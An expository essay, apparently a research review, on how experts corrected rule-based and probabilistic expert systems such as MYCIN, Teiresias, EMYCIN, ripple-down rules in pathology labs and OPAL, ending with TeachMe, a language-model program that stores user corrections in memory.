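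Drawing a black ball first leaves the probability of the mixed urn at one in three, because it rules out the all-white urn but makes the all-black urn more likely. Drawing a white ball first also leaves the probability unchanged. But a white ball followed by a black one proves that the urn is the mixed one. The rule "if black, then mixed urn" therefore needs a certainty factor of 0 on the first draw and 1 after a white ball. With a factor of 0 for each color, MYCIN's formula would give the two draws a combined factor of 0, when the correct value is 1.

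The failure comes from having more than two possible answers, not from double counting, since the draws in this example don't influence one another. "Not the mixed urn" covers two different urns, and each draw changes which of them is the more likely alternative. The proof behind the example applies to any set of three or more hypotheses of which exactly one is true, if two or more pieces of evidence bear on them. Identifying an organism with MYCIN was a problem of this kind, because an organism belongs to only one species.

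Uncertain rules are modular under some conditions. If there are only two urns and each ball is put back after it is drawn, one certainty factor per color is enough. In general, the pieces of evidence must be independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman and Horvitz think real domains almost never meet these conditions, which seems right for medicine.

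The argument is a stronger objection to the plan for correcting MYCIN than to MYCIN's advice. It shows that one fixed number can't be right in every situation, but not how often the error would change a prescription. Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment suggests that such changes may have been rare. But an expert who corrects a rule chooses its number while thinking about one patient, and that number may be wrong for the next patient even if the expert judged the first case perfectly.

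The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of side effect. Heckerman and Horvitz assume a logic in which a conclusion, once proved, stays proved. In XCON, changing one rule could affect later ones even though none of the rules had certainty factors.

Belief networks have a weaker form of modularity. After adding or deleting a variable, the expert has to reassess the probabilities only for variables whose incoming links changed. But first the expert has to decide which links should change, which may require thinking about the whole network.

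### Getting the probabilities

A variable with several causes needs a table that gives a probability for every combination of them. The alarm's two causes have four combinations, while ten causes that can each be present or absent would have 1,024. Kim and Pearl called such a table "rather troublesome to obtain from experts" and proposed calculating it from simpler judgments about one cause at a time.

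Suppose a burglary alone sets off the alarm with probability 0.9 and an earthquake alone with probability 0.5. The alarm stays silent only if both fail to set it off, so with both present it sounds with probability 1 - 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. With ten causes, the user would have to estimate only ten probabilities. MYCIN used the same arithmetic to combine positive evidence for a hypothesis, whereas here it combines causes of an effect. This shortcut is reasonable for alarms, where each cause can set off the alarm by itself. It would be wrong for two drugs that are harmless separately and dangerous together, and a user would have to recognize when causes interact like this.

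Kim and Pearl also had the user judge how likely an effect is given its cause, whereas MYCIN's rules required judging how likely a cause is given its effect. They wrote that people judge more easily and accurately from cause to effect, and cited a 1981 article by Michael Burns and Pearl. But an earlier report by Burns and Pearl, apparently on the same experiment, doesn't support the claim about accuracy.

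For *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* (1980), Burns and Pearl asked 107 undergraduates 24 yes-or-no questions about themselves, such as whether they had taken music lessons as children and whether they played an instrument now. Then 58 graduate students estimated the proportions, and earned more for closer estimates. Some estimates went from cause to effect (of those who had lessons, how many play now?) and some from effect to cause (of those who play now, how many had lessons?).

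People's estimates were about equally accurate whether they reasoned from causes to effects or from effects to causes. Nine comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and six of them favored reasoning from causes. Reasoning from causes did consistently better for music lessons but consistently worse for typing lessons and typing speed. Burns and Pearl had expected a clearer advantage and said they were surprised. The estimators were students judging everyday matters, so specialists judging their own field might do better in one direction or the other.

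The experiment also found that in 65 percent of cases, the true proportion was closer to 0 or 1 than the average estimate was. If people estimate the probability of a burglary the same way, a user could easily enter 0.05 when 0.01 was right, which would raise the probability of a burglary after the alarm from 0.34 to 0.72.

A program like Convince also depends on a more basic assumption, that people are better at the small judgments they enter than at the large one the program calculates from them. Burns and Pearl tested this too, by calculating each proportion from a student's other estimates and comparing it with direct estimates of the same proportion. The calculated figure was better in only five of the nine significant comparisons. They warned that breaking up a judgment at the expense of simplicity can make it worse. So if Holmes feels that 0.34 is much too low, either his feeling or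 one of the numbers he entered may be wrong.

### Knowing what to change

Even if Holmes is right that 0.34 is too low, he can't tell from the calculation which number to correct. He could raise the burglary prior to 0.05, as above, or leave it at 0.01 and decide that an earthquake sets off the alarm only about 19 percent of the time. Either change gives a burglary probability of 0.72 after the alarm and 0.05 after the radio report, and the earthquake probabilities also match.

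So once the alarm has sounded, the two repairs are indistinguishable. They differ in how common burglaries are and how often the alarm should sound. The alarm should sound about 7 percent of the time with the first repair and 1.4 percent with the second. Holmes could choose between them with a record of past alarms, but not by further studying the case that made him doubt the program. Teiresias's guided search had left its expert with a similar choice among several repairs for Albert Hall.

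A missing variable is harder to notice than a wrong number. Holmes thought of April Fools' Day only after he heard the radio report. Until he added it to the network, the network would have given precise probabilities that took no account of pranks. Recalculating them could not have produced the idea, because propagation works only on variables that somebody has put in.

The links can be wrong too. The network has no direct link from burglary to phone call, which means that a burglary affects the chance of a call only by setting off the alarm. Heckerman and Horvitz note that this would be false if Holmes suspected the neighbor of being the thief. He would then need to add a direct link, but that would create a second path from burglary to phone call, which the 1983 method doesn't allow. If Convince kept that restriction, Holmes might have had to remove another correct link to add this one.

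No trial of Convince with users is known. The 1983 paper describes the program's method as compatible with the way experts reason, but contains no experiment with experts. Nobody seems to have measured whether people could find and fix a mistake in a network they had built with the program, so no known figures support the 2022 verdict of "limited success" in Convince's case.

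## Who corrected the rules in practice

There is no record of anyone using Convince, but several people who worked on Teiresias described what happened to it. Infectious disease specialists never made Teiresias part of their regular work. As MYCIN grew, they mostly told a knowledge engineer what to change, and the engineer went through the six-step cycle that Davis had hoped to shorten.

### What became of Teiresias

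In the last chapter of *TEIRESIAS* (1980), the draft of his book, Davis wrote that the program was still quite rough and that users had not yet tested it rigorously. He found some of its tools "conceptually neat" but wasn't sure an expert with a large knowledge base would find them the most useful. Trying the program with a number of experts might show that they needed help with more mundane problems first.

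Teiresias was also slow. It ran alongside MYCIN on a PDP-10, a large computer that many people used at once. The two no longer fit in its memory, so they had to keep fetching data from the disk, and Davis considered Teiresias too slow even under the machine's normal load.

The session with Albert Hall dates from December 1975. By 1977 the project's medical collaborators were moving on for other reasons, and *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the group had largely stopped developing the infectious disease knowledge base. The group retired it in 1978, although studies had found MYCIN's decisions excellent. Specialists so had only a year or two to use Teiresias on rules that anybody was still trying to improve.

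MYCIN also never went into service. The group had intended to test it on hospital wards but didn't. On a ward, physicians would have come across wrong answers during their work, and a specialist would have had a reason to fix them because they affected a patient's treatment. Instead, a specialist had to run consultations just to look for mistakes. Few physicians wanted to type anything, and each consultation required typing dozens of answers, a number that rose as the knowledge base grew.

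### Two ways to count success

The MYCIN group's two sets of goals may help explain why Buchanan and Shortliffe called Teiresias "highly successful" even though it was used so little. The medical goal was a system that doctors could and would use. The goal in artificial intelligence was to find out how far rules could take a program toward expert performance. The group often had to choose which to spend its time and money on. No agency would pay for both, so the group applied for funding for each separately. After the first three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, it found money only for the artificial intelligence research.

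Buchanan and Shortliffe judged Teiresias as an experiment of that second kind. In *Knowledge Engineering* they credit it with showing that a program could summarize its own rules and use the summary to interpret new ones and point out gaps. One working session is enough to show that, even if Davis created the fault in it himself. They also credit it with showing that a specific wrong answer effectively focuses an expert's attention. Teiresias alone is weak evidence for this, because so few experts had tried it. Better evidence came from years of ordinary work between specialists and engineers, in which the specialists found it easier to criticize the rules on a particular case than in the abstract.

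The group had also made a more practical promise in a proposal to the National Institutes of Health, where Cohen, Buchanan and colleagues described a prototype for acquiring knowledge as an aid to the experts who modify and extend the knowledge base. By that standard Teiresias failed, or at least never got far enough to succeed. Buchanan and Shortliffe write that specialists never used it "routinely in its entirety". Specialists may have used it occasionally or used some of its parts, but Buchanan and Shortliffe don't say how much.

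Few experts used Teiresias, and nobody tested whether experts could correct MYCIN with it. The 2022 verdict of "limited success" is therefore fair as a description of how little Teiresias was used, but it would be misleading to read it as saying that experts tried to correct MYCIN and failed.

### Why the group still needed knowledge engineers

*Major Lessons from This Work*, by Buchanan and Shortliffe, describes the group's attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers as "largely unsuccessful". They thought experts with little training could probably manage with tools like Stanford's in a very simple field. But the more complex the field, the less time its experts seemed to have. They give no figures for this, and it may only mean that specialists in difficult fields are busy. The lack of time would still be a serious obstacle, because a complex field also needs more rules and more care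 about how they combine.

The group had considered leaving out the expert as well. A program might have extracted rules from journal articles, but someone would first have had to rewrite the articles in simpler English, which seemed likely to take as much intellectual work as writing the rules. The group also considered having a program learn rules from patient records, but didn't have the resources to try it.

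In practice, engineers corrected the rules. Buchanan and Shortliffe called them "transducers", devices that convert a signal from one form into another, but the job was less mechanical than the word suggests. The engineers also had to reinterpret what new experts said until those experts had learned MYCIN's view of their field. Davis hoped that a program could eventually take over part of this work, but he left that for later research. An expert who thought in flowcharts would describe a whole sequence of decisions, and the program would turn it into separate rules, perhaps with a metarule to keep them in order.

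The engineer also kept the experts interested. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* attributes much of the early progress to Shortliffe, who could quickly show Stanley Cohen and Stanton Axline what the rules they had stated at each meeting actually did. They could talk to him in ordinary language, and he understood what they were trying to do.

Victor Yu, the physician behind the meningitis rules, comes closest to the expert Davis had in mind, but he worked as a member of the project, alongside engineers. The group's emails from February 1976, reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, show how they divided the work. Yu's rules didn't yet clearly separate which organism the patient has from which organisms the treatment should cover. These can differ because a physician may want to cover a dangerous organism that probably isn't there. Buchanan asked Carli Scott, the project's first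 full-time employee, to separate the two, and then to work on how MYCIN represented time while Yu continued with the medicine. Teiresias would hardly have led Yu to that separation, because it searched for a faulty or missing rule, and the problem was what a whole set of rules was about.

The group built tools for engineers more readily than for experts. One tool, largely written by Jan Aikins, counted how often each rule succeeded. Some rules never did, though MYCIN had tried them many times. Such a rule might cover a rare condition that none of the test patients had, in which case the group left it alone, or someone might have miscopied its conditions. Other rules succeeded every time, occasionally for patients they shouldn't have applied to. An engineer could use the counts to find rules to check, but interpreting the counts required knowledge of both the medicine and the program.

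Looking back, Buchanan and Shortliffe believed they had underestimated how much intellectual effort a good knowledge base takes and how much an expert needs to know about the whole system. Underestimating what experts needed to know did more damage to the original plan, because experts can't learn how a program works from a tool that hides it from them.

### When experts disagreed

Another expert may not accept a correction. In the same exchange of emails, Aikins passed on a warning from Kenneth Vosti, a professor of infectious diseases at Stanford, that even if the Stanford specialists agreed on the right certainty factors, specialists on the East Coast probably wouldn't. Aikins concluded that defining the numbers too precisely would invite disagreement, and that a doctor elsewhere might refuse to use MYCIN because of them.

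Yu thought the group should invite disagreement. The program dealt with human lives, he wrote, and if a physician on the East Coast disagreed and had data, "we had better know about it". Aikins also worried that arguing over numbers would take time from adding medical knowledge. Yu answered by citing the parable in the Gospel of Matthew about the man who built his house on rock.

Shortliffe expected physicians to agree fairly closely on the numbers already in MYCIN. Clancey and Cooper's rounding experiment later suggested that small differences in the numbers would seldom change a prescription, so such disagreements may have mattered less than Aikins feared.

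In the last of MYCIN's three evaluations, specialists from outside Stanford disagreed with its treatment recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's own experts. This was an excellent result for MYCIN, but it also means that specialists sometimes rejected each other's advice. An answer that one specialist considered wrong might have seemed reasonable to another, so a correction might have replaced the preference of one school of thought with that of another.

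Teiresias could keep each expert's changes in a separate file until the others agreed to them, but it could not help them reach agreement. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, it made little difference whether one expert or several made small additions. Problems arose when experts used different concepts, not just different words for the same concept, and the group had no tool for handling this. MYCIN stored a rule's author, date, justification and literature references, but it could only print them.

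The group responded by putting a single "czar" in charge of the knowledge base. This was sensible, but it moved the project further from the original plan, because even a specialist with a perfect rule-editing program would still have needed the czar's approval before a correction reached anyone else.

### EMYCIN and the ARL editor

Specialists didn't take up Teiresias, but much of it survived in EMYCIN, the general version of MYCIN. William van Melle had started working on the idea of a general version in the fall of 1974, when he used a Pontiac service manual to write 15 rules for finding faults in a car horn. *Use of the MYCIN Inference Engine* reports that EMYCIN's debugging facilities were very similar to Teiresias's, and Davis notes that much of his rule editor also went into EMYCIN.

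The intended user changed with EMYCIN, whose designers concentrated on the people who build expert systems. They wanted to reduce the effort that a knowledge engineer spends helping an expert, and no longer aimed to remove the engineer.

The sample session in EMYCIN's manual, which creates a toy adviser on business problems, shows how much a builder had to understand. Before entering any rules, the builder has to name the central object (a company), list the facts to ask about every company and the conclusions to look for, and specify whether each can have one value or several. The builder then enters the first rule, that a company with a payroll problem and more than 1,000 employees should use a large computer. When the builder later tries the program on an inventory problem at Stanford, it can't reach a conclusion because it has no rule about inventory.

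EMYCIN also had a new way to type rules, the Abbreviated Rule Language or ARL. A set of conditions in ARL looks like this:

SITE = BLOOD, SICKDEGREE > 2, -BURNED OR NUMCULS + NUMPOS LE 3

In plain English, the conditions are that the culture came from the blood, the patient's degree of sickness is above 2, and either the patient has no burns or two counts add up to 3 or less. The same conditions in LISP take several lines of nested brackets.

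ARL suited the terse way experts tended to state rules, and it avoided the guesswork that had led Teiresias to misread every condition of Rule 383. But the person typing had to know that the number of cultures was named something like NUMCULS in the program, which a specialist visiting for an afternoon wouldn't have known.

*Major Lessons from This Work* cites the ARL editor as a tool that both experts and engineers had used, but describes Teiresias only as a model of how experts could refine a knowledge base without an engineer. Some experts evidently learned the notation that the ARL editor, the simpler of the two tools, required.

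### Building SACON and CLOT

Bennett and Engelmore give figures for the work on two systems in *Experience Using EMYCIN*. SACON advised engineers on using MARC, a program that simulates how structures such as aircraft wings behave under load. MARC took about a year to learn properly. CLOT diagnosed bleeding disorders.

| | SACON | CLOT |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the knowledge | An expert on MARC | A third-year medical student |
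| Rules | 170 | About 60 |
| Time | About two person-months for the expert, and as much again to implement and test the rules | About 60 person-hours, over three days |
| Average time per rule | About 4 hours | About 1 hour |

EMYCIN's tools had improved between the two projects, and Bennett and Engelmore thought this contributed to CLOT's "remarkable rapidity". They found ARL useful, along with a checker that caught typing mistakes and overlaps between rules. But the tools don't explain the whole difference, because CLOT was a much smaller system and no experienced physician had refined its rules. Bennett and Engelmore expected that such refinement would now go faster, but hadn't had a chance to test this. SACON's figures also leave out meetings, demonstrations, report writing and the work of defining the problem.

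Even with these tools, experts had to spend a lot of time on rules. At SACON's average of four hours a rule, MYCIN's almost 500 rules would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, perhaps half of it the expert's. Correcting a finished system takes less time, but Bennett and Engelmore estimated that each further rule for SACON would still take about two hours.

Much of that time went on conversation between people. The expert and the engineer first have to choose a manageable part of the subject and agree on the main steps of the reasoning. Bennett and Engelmore warn that without such a plan the expert typically produces "a confused and unusable web of facts". In the middle phase they write most of the rules. Adding single rules for obscure cases, the work that Teiresias suited, becomes their main task only in the last phase. Bennett and Engelmore found that at every stage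 an expert could hold only a small fraction of these exchanges with the program itself.

The most productive method used to gather rules for SACON needed no computer. The knowledge engineer would "play EMYCIN", working backward from a goal as the inference engine would, and ask the expert for a rule whenever one was needed. This produced much of the knowledge base and taught the expert in detail how the program worked, so he could then come up with more rules.

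Bennett later tried to automate part of the first phase with ROGET, a program that asked an expert about the goals of a new system, the evidence available and the conclusions to draw from it. ROGET started with no information about the expert's subject, but it contained information about how earlier knowledge bases were organized. For example, they often separated laboratory results from people's own reports. Buchanan and Shortliffe considered ROGET an important step in codifying the engineer's skill, but thought much more work remained.

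## Rule systems that experts did maintain themselves

In the early 1990s, a trainee specialist at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney built up about 2,000 rules for an expert system in daily use there, without a knowledge engineer. The system, PEIRS, used ripple-down rules, a method Paul Compton and R. Jansen had proposed a few years earlier after watching an ordinary rule-based program become increasingly hard to maintain.

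### GARVAN-ES1

GARVAN-ES1, at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, added comments to thyroid test reports to help general practitioners interpret them. It produced about 6,000 interpretations a year from 1984. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) notes that Buchanan counted it among the first four medical expert systems to reach routine use. *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, by Gaines and Compton, reports that the system had reached about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses and had become difficult to maintain.

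Even if the program had once been nearly perfect, it would have needed regular correction, because the cases kept changing. Gaines and Compton split 43,472 thyroid cases from late 1979 to early 1990 into eight consecutive batches and had a computer derive rules from each. The rules from the first batch were wrong on 0.5 percent of that batch, 4.3 percent of the next and 12.3 percent of the last. A change in hospital procedures around 1984 caused part of the increase.

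Compton and Jansen blamed the difficulty on how experts explain themselves. They argued that experts justify why a decision is correct but never report how they reached it, and that the justification varies with the context. A specialist asked why a patient has one disorder and not another may name the feature that separates the two, but that feature could be a poor guide to patients who have neither. Ripple-down rules apply such an answer only in the context where the expert gave it.

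### A correction as an exception

Each ripple-down rule can have exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The program starts with a default answer, such as "no thyroid disorder", and then tries the rules that could override it. When a rule applies, the program tries that rule's exceptions. When a rule doesn't apply, the program tries the next one in line. Each answer comes from exactly one rule, the last one that applied, so there are no certainty factors to add up.

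If the answer is wrong, the correction works like this:

1. The expert enters the right conclusion.
2. The program finds the rule that gave the wrong one, and retrieves the case stored with it. This is the case that originally prompted someone to write the rule.
3. The expert compares the two cases and picks one or more features that separate the new case from the old one.
4. The program makes those features the conditions of a new rule and attaches it as an exception to the old rule.
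5. The program stores the new case with the new rule.

Gaines and Compton give real thyroid cases but identify the diagnoses only by number. Three of these cases are enough to show two corrections. T3 is a thyroid hormone, FTI is an index of another thyroid hormone, and TSH is the hormone that stimulates the thyroid.

| | Patient 2 | Patient 25 | Patient 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 and FTI | Low | Low | Low |
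| TSH | Normal | High | High |
| Marked as sick | Yes | No | Yes |
| Marked as ovulatory | No | Yes | No |
| Right diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

The program has a rule, stored with patient 2, that low T3 and low FTI mean diagnosis 32. Patient 25 meets both conditions, so the program wrongly gives her diagnosis 32. Her TSH is high and patient 2's was normal, so the expert adds an exception that gives diagnosis 11 when TSH is high.

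Patient 41 also has a high TSH, so the program gives her diagnosis 11, and this is wrong again. Compared with patient 25, she is sick, she isn't marked as ovulatory, and she has a borderline flag on her TSH. The expert could use any of these differences or all of them, and picks the sickness. The rules now look like this:

- If T3 and FTI are low, diagnosis 32 (patient 2).
  - Except if TSH is high, diagnosis 11 (patient 25).
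    - Except if the patient is sick, diagnosis 15 (patient 41).

The newest rule's only condition is that the patient is sick. In MYCIN, such a rule would have applied to every sick patient. Patient 2 is also sick, but her TSH is normal, so the program never reaches the new rule and her diagnosis stays at 32.

Unlike experts using Teiresias, experts using ripple-down rules didn't have to decide which rule had caused an error. They always corrected it by adding an exception to the last rule that applied, whether or not that rule was medically wrong. They didn't edit the old rule, because then they would also have had to check the cases under the rule above it. As a result, a bad rule stayed in the knowledge base permanently, and experts kept adding exceptions to it.

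The protection for earlier patients covers only the cases that the program has stored. Suppose an earlier patient with low T3, low FTI and high TSH was sick and correctly got diagnosis 11. If nobody stored her case, the new rule would change her diagnosis to 15 without warning. Still, the new rule can only affect patients who would otherwise have fallen under one particular rule, and anyone who notices the mistake can add another exception.

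Sometimes two cases have identical recorded features but different diagnoses. The expert then has to gather more data, accept that the diagnosis is uncertain, or add a new attribute that separates them.

### PEIRS at St Vincent's Hospital

Gaines and Compton report that rebuilding GARVAN-ES1 with ripple-down rules took about 550 simpler rules, and that the rate of writing them rose from about two a day to ten an hour. On 1,514 cases not used in writing them, handmade rules of this kind were wrong 2.8 percent of the time. But they describe the rebuild as Compton's own work, and the thyroid cases already had diagnoses attached, which made the task much easier than correcting a program during a day's work at a hospital.

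PEIRS is better evidence because it was in routine use from 1991 to 1995. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to Compton's book on the method, describes how PEIRS generated comments on chemical pathology results, such as blood tests. A registrar, a doctor training in the specialty, built about 200 rules before routine use began and about 1,800 afterwards. The laboratory issued around 500 reports a day, and PEIRS supplied comments for about 100 of them. Its developers put its accuracy at 95 percent.

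A pathologist at St Vincent's checked each of these comments before it went out, so mistakes were found during work that was being done anyway. This probably explains much of the difference from Teiresias, since MYCIN's specialists had to go looking for mistakes. Without PEIRS, a pathologist who wanted a specific comment had to choose one from a list or write it, so adding a rule could save that work for the next similar patient.

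Although experts could maintain the rules without a knowledge engineer, Richards expects that one will usually help at the outset to decide which attributes the cases have, prepare the data and train the expert. Somebody also had to connect PEIRS to the laboratory's computers. PEIRS eventually ended because the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't send it cases or receive its comments.

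### Commercial laboratories

People from the PEIRS project then helped found Pacific Knowledge Systems, a company that sells the method to laboratories and now trades as Beamtree. Glenn Edwards, the first author of the main medical paper on PEIRS, was the company's chief executive by 2000 (Skjei, *Promise versus practice of expert systems*). Compton has a small shareholding, which the appendix discloses. Richards has no declared stake, but she has published with Compton and takes some of her figures from people at the company. Most of the evidence on later use therefore comes from people with a reason to present the method in a good light.

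Richards reported about 100 knowledge bases in 14 laboratories. Experts took about a minute per rule on average, even in knowledge bases with thousands of rules. The appendix, written later, reports more than 800 knowledge bases at over 90 sites, the largest with about 16,000 rules. Chemical pathologists write the rules themselves after a few days of training, although company staff may provide a small set to start from.

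One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and ten hours or less in each later year. The total was at most about 100 hours, or two minutes a rule, compared with the two hours a rule that Bennett and Engelmore estimated for SACON. The two figures measure different things, because the pathologist has usually noticed what is unusual about a case before the two minutes begin. Ripple-down rules are also small, averaging 1.3 conditions each in the rebuilt thyroid system.

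*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011), by Compton and colleagues, used the company's logs of its customers' activity. The logs show that experts kept adding rules for years, and did so quickly regardless of the size or age of the knowledge base. This is stronger evidence than anyone's recollection, and it directly answers the doubt that busy specialists would bother to add rules. It doesn't show that the rules were right, or whether experts in other fields would also keep adding them.

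Beamtree (2023) reports that 12 laboratories sent out 85.4 percent of 7.5 million reports without a human check between April and September 2011, a figure the company likes to cite. Pathologists wrote the rules that decided which reports to hold back, so the percentage mainly measures how far they trusted the system and doesn't settle the question of its accuracy. The head of Clinipath Laboratories in Perth, a customer quoted by CAP Today, also linked automatic release to trust. His laboratory was releasing 70 to 95 percent of results automatically in several areas, and he expected the share to rise "as we become more confident".

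The evidence lacks a controlled comparison in which similar experts maintain similar systems with and without ripple-down rules. In *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, Menzies, an early collaborator of Compton's, called for an experiment on ripple-down rules and related tools.

### Where the corrections come from

The method needs a steady supply of cases and someone to notice when the program gets one wrong. Experts can enter invented cases or write some rules in advance, as they did for PEIRS, but then they again have to guess what knowledge the program needs. A pathology laboratory meets both needs because it produces hundreds of reports a day and has a specialist responsible for them.

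If a laboratory trusts the system enough to release most of its reports unchecked, no pathologist sees the mistakes in them, and nobody writes the exceptions. Richards describes a partial remedy that Edwards worked on. The program recorded the feature values that had occurred with each conclusion, and warned the pathologist when a new case had a value outside that record. These warnings could draw attention to an unfamiliar patient before anyone had found an error. The program needed extra knowledge to suppress silly warnings, such as one about whether a male patient was ovulatory.

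### Repetition and the order of cases

An exception works only under the rule it belongs to, so an expert has to enter more widely applicable knowledge several times. If being sick changed the diagnosis under five different thyroid rules, an expert might have to add it in five places. Gaines and Compton's figures give a rough idea of how much repetition this causes. An algorithm given all 9,514 cases at once fit them perfectly with 174 ripple-down rules, against about 550 written by hand. The difference in total conditions was smaller, 478 against 731. But when the algorithm was given only the first 8,000 cases, it was wrong on 2.3 percent of the rest, not much better than the 2.8 percent for the handmade rules. The repetition adds work without reducing accuracy much, and the extra work is tolerable because each rule takes an expert only a minute or two.

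The order in which cases arrive also affects which diagnosis later patients get. Suppose patient 41 had come before patient 25. The expert would probably have used her high TSH to separate her from patient 2, and attached diagnosis 15 to it. Patient 25 would then have needed an exception, and the expert might have chosen "ovulatory" for it. All three patients would still get the right diagnoses. But a later patient with the same hormone levels who was neither sick nor ovulatory would now get diagnosis 15, where the original rules give 11. The expert can't tell from the stored cases which is right. Defenders answer that the next wrong diagnosis will lead to another exception. That is fair if a pathologist checks the reports, but less reassuring if they go out unread.

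PEIRS had a more awkward kind of repetition. Only one rule could supply the conclusion for each case, so a report with two comments needed a rule that combined them, and each new combination needed another rule. Compton, in *Paul Compton's home page*, calls this restriction to one conclusion the system's limitation. In the mid-1990s Byeong Ho Kang, Compton and Phil Preston published a version that follows every path that applies, so it can give several conclusions. The commercial laboratories use this version.

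This loosens the original restriction, since a new rule can apply to many more of the stored cases. The program has to show the expert those cases so the expert can add conditions that exclude them. Richards reports that experts usually arrive at a precise enough rule after seeing two or three cases. Several rules can also give the same wrong conclusion at once, and each then needs its own exception. The commercial version can copy the expert's first exception to the other rules.

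### Tasks with connected answers

Choosing a comment for a laboratory report is classification, which means picking from a set of possible answers. Ripple-down rules might not work for a task like XCON's, where the program has to build something from parts that affect one another. In *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method*, Compton, Ramadan and colleagues extended the method to such a task, designing procedures for ion chromatography, a way of separating charged particles in a liquid.

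Richards describes work on the same subject in which each component of the procedure had its own set of ripple-down rules. The program ran the rules repeatedly and used the conclusions of each round as facts in the next. So the extension is possible, but a correction to one component can change the facts that another component's rules depend on, much as in XCON. Richards adds that the technique often offered too many alternatives, which made the useful ones hard to pick out.

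Ghassan Beydoun and Achim Hoffmann ran into a similar problem when they let the conclusion of one set of ripple-down rules serve as a condition in another. Experts could then define a concept once and reuse it, which should reduce repetition. But they found that changing a single concept made it harder to keep the whole knowledge base consistent. Simple ripple-down rules limit side effects so well largely because no rule uses another rule's conclusion as a condition.

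Ripple-down rules have also succeeded outside pathology, mostly with separate decisions. IBM researchers used them to clean up Indian street addresses. According to the appendix, the rules did about as well as statistical learning methods on addresses from the area that supplied the training data, and much better on addresses from all over India. A retail system used by Tesco apparently had hundreds of thousands of rules by 2006, for jobs such as suggesting products. But in all but one of the industrial uses listed in the appendix, the person who promoted the method had worked with it before. The method seems to have spread mainly through people who had already seen it work, and its success in other fields may depend on having such a person.

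### OPAL: treatment plans through forms

The Stanford group behind ONCOCIN, the cancer treatment program whose rules Suwa and colleagues had checked, narrowed the expert's task differently. A grant abstract on Grantome describes a program called OPAL, meant to let cancer specialists enter the treatment plans of new drug trials without help from computer scientists.

A specialist using OPAL filled in forms. The developers had already decided what a treatment plan could contain, such as drug combinations, doses, and lower doses for patients with low blood counts, and how ONCOCIN would use each entry. *Conceptual models for automatic generation of knowledge-acquisition tools* (Eriksson and Musen, 1993) describes entry programs in general as letting users supply knowledge according to a model that the developers define in advance.

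The forms removed most of the difficulty of stating a rule. A specialist who fills in a blank for a dose doesn't need to know the program's internal names or worry about the order of conditions, and the program has no English sentence to misread, as Teiresias did. The subject also helped, because a trial's treatment plan is a written document that a specialist can copy from and check the form against.

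The forms were less helpful to someone who had found a wrong recommendation but didn't know what had caused it. OPAL could make it easy to change a dose, but the specialist still had to know that the dose was the problem. Ripple-down rules, by contrast, determine where a correction goes and leave the expert free to choose its conditions, even to invent a new attribute.

Filling in forms also takes longer if the expert first has to learn how the program divides up the subject. In a later trial at Stanford of another way of entering knowledge, participants typically needed 15 to 20 hours to understand the underlying method and three or four more to learn the tool. Physicians then took a median of three hours to enter knowledge about monitoring children's growth, which someone had already gathered for them. The trial didn't test OPAL and covered a different subject, but it shows that entering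 the knowledge can be a small part of the work.

The Stanford group still expected to need engineers. The same grant was to pay for tools that would let a knowledge engineer encode whatever physicians couldn't enter directly, and create entry programs for other branches of medicine. Musen later automated part of that second job with Protégé, which generated programs like OPAL from a general description of a task. An engineer still had to write the description, and a specialist whose treatment plan didn't fit the forms still had to ask for new ones.

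## Correcting a language model by storing what users say

In 2022, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues presented TeachMe, a question-answering program, as a modern version of Teiresias's goal. It accepts any English sentence as a correction, whereas OPAL used fixed forms. TeachMe's knowledge comes from a language model, a program that has learned from a very large number of examples to produce text. That knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, so there is no rule for a user to edit. TeachMe instead leaves the model unchanged and saves each correction as a sentence in a separate list, called its memory, which it searches when it gets a new question.

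### A magnet and a penny

TeachMe answers questions about everyday science and gives reasons. For each possible answer, a language model writes a short argument, usually with two or three premises. TeachMe gives each premise back to the model as a yes-or-no question and drops the argument if the model answers no to any of them. It then scores the remaining arguments and uses the conclusion of the highest-scoring one as its answer.

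In the published example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny:

1. TeachMe answers that it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal.
2. The user disagrees and types that a penny is made of copper.
3. TeachMe tries again with that sentence as a premise. The answer is still yes, but the other premise is now that a magnet can attract copper.
4. The user marks this premise as false, and TeachMe stores the opposite, "A magnet cannot attract copper."
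5. TeachMe now answers that a magnet can't attract a penny, and the user accepts.

Both of the user's corrections are now in memory. If someone later asks about a copper pan, TeachMe uses a standard ranking formula called BM25 to find up to five stored sentences that share words with the question. It adds them to the model's input along with the question. It also has the model generate an argument that begins with each sentence, plus one with no set opening. The sentences it finds include the one about magnets and copper, and TeachMe answers the question about the pan correctly.

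The user didn't need to learn a notation or know how the program works. But the sentence about copper, like Rule 383, fixes the case at hand and is wrong for some others, a flaw the Stanford group would have recognized. American pennies have been mostly zinc since 1982, and British ones have been copper-plated steel since 1992, so a magnet does attract a recent British penny.

### The two experiments

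The larger experiment used a simulated teacher instead of people. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, OBQA and QuaRTz, in which each right answer comes with a "core fact" such as "Metals conduct electricity". Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the simulated teacher added that question's core fact to the memory. TeachMe then answered test questions without further help.

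| | OBQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions | 4,957 | 1,348 |
| Test questions | 500 | 557 |
| Model answering directly, without arguments | 75.2% right | 74.1% right |
| TeachMe with an empty memory | 72.6% right | 73.6% right |
| TeachMe after teaching | 77.0% right | 75.9% right |

The teacher had to correct TeachMe on only about a quarter of the training questions. This selective correction worked well, since scores were at most about one percentage point higher when Dalvi Mishra and colleagues stored the core facts for all the questions. But after all the teaching, TeachMe was only 1.8 points ahead of the model alone on each set, partly because writing out arguments had made it slightly less accurate than the model to begin with.

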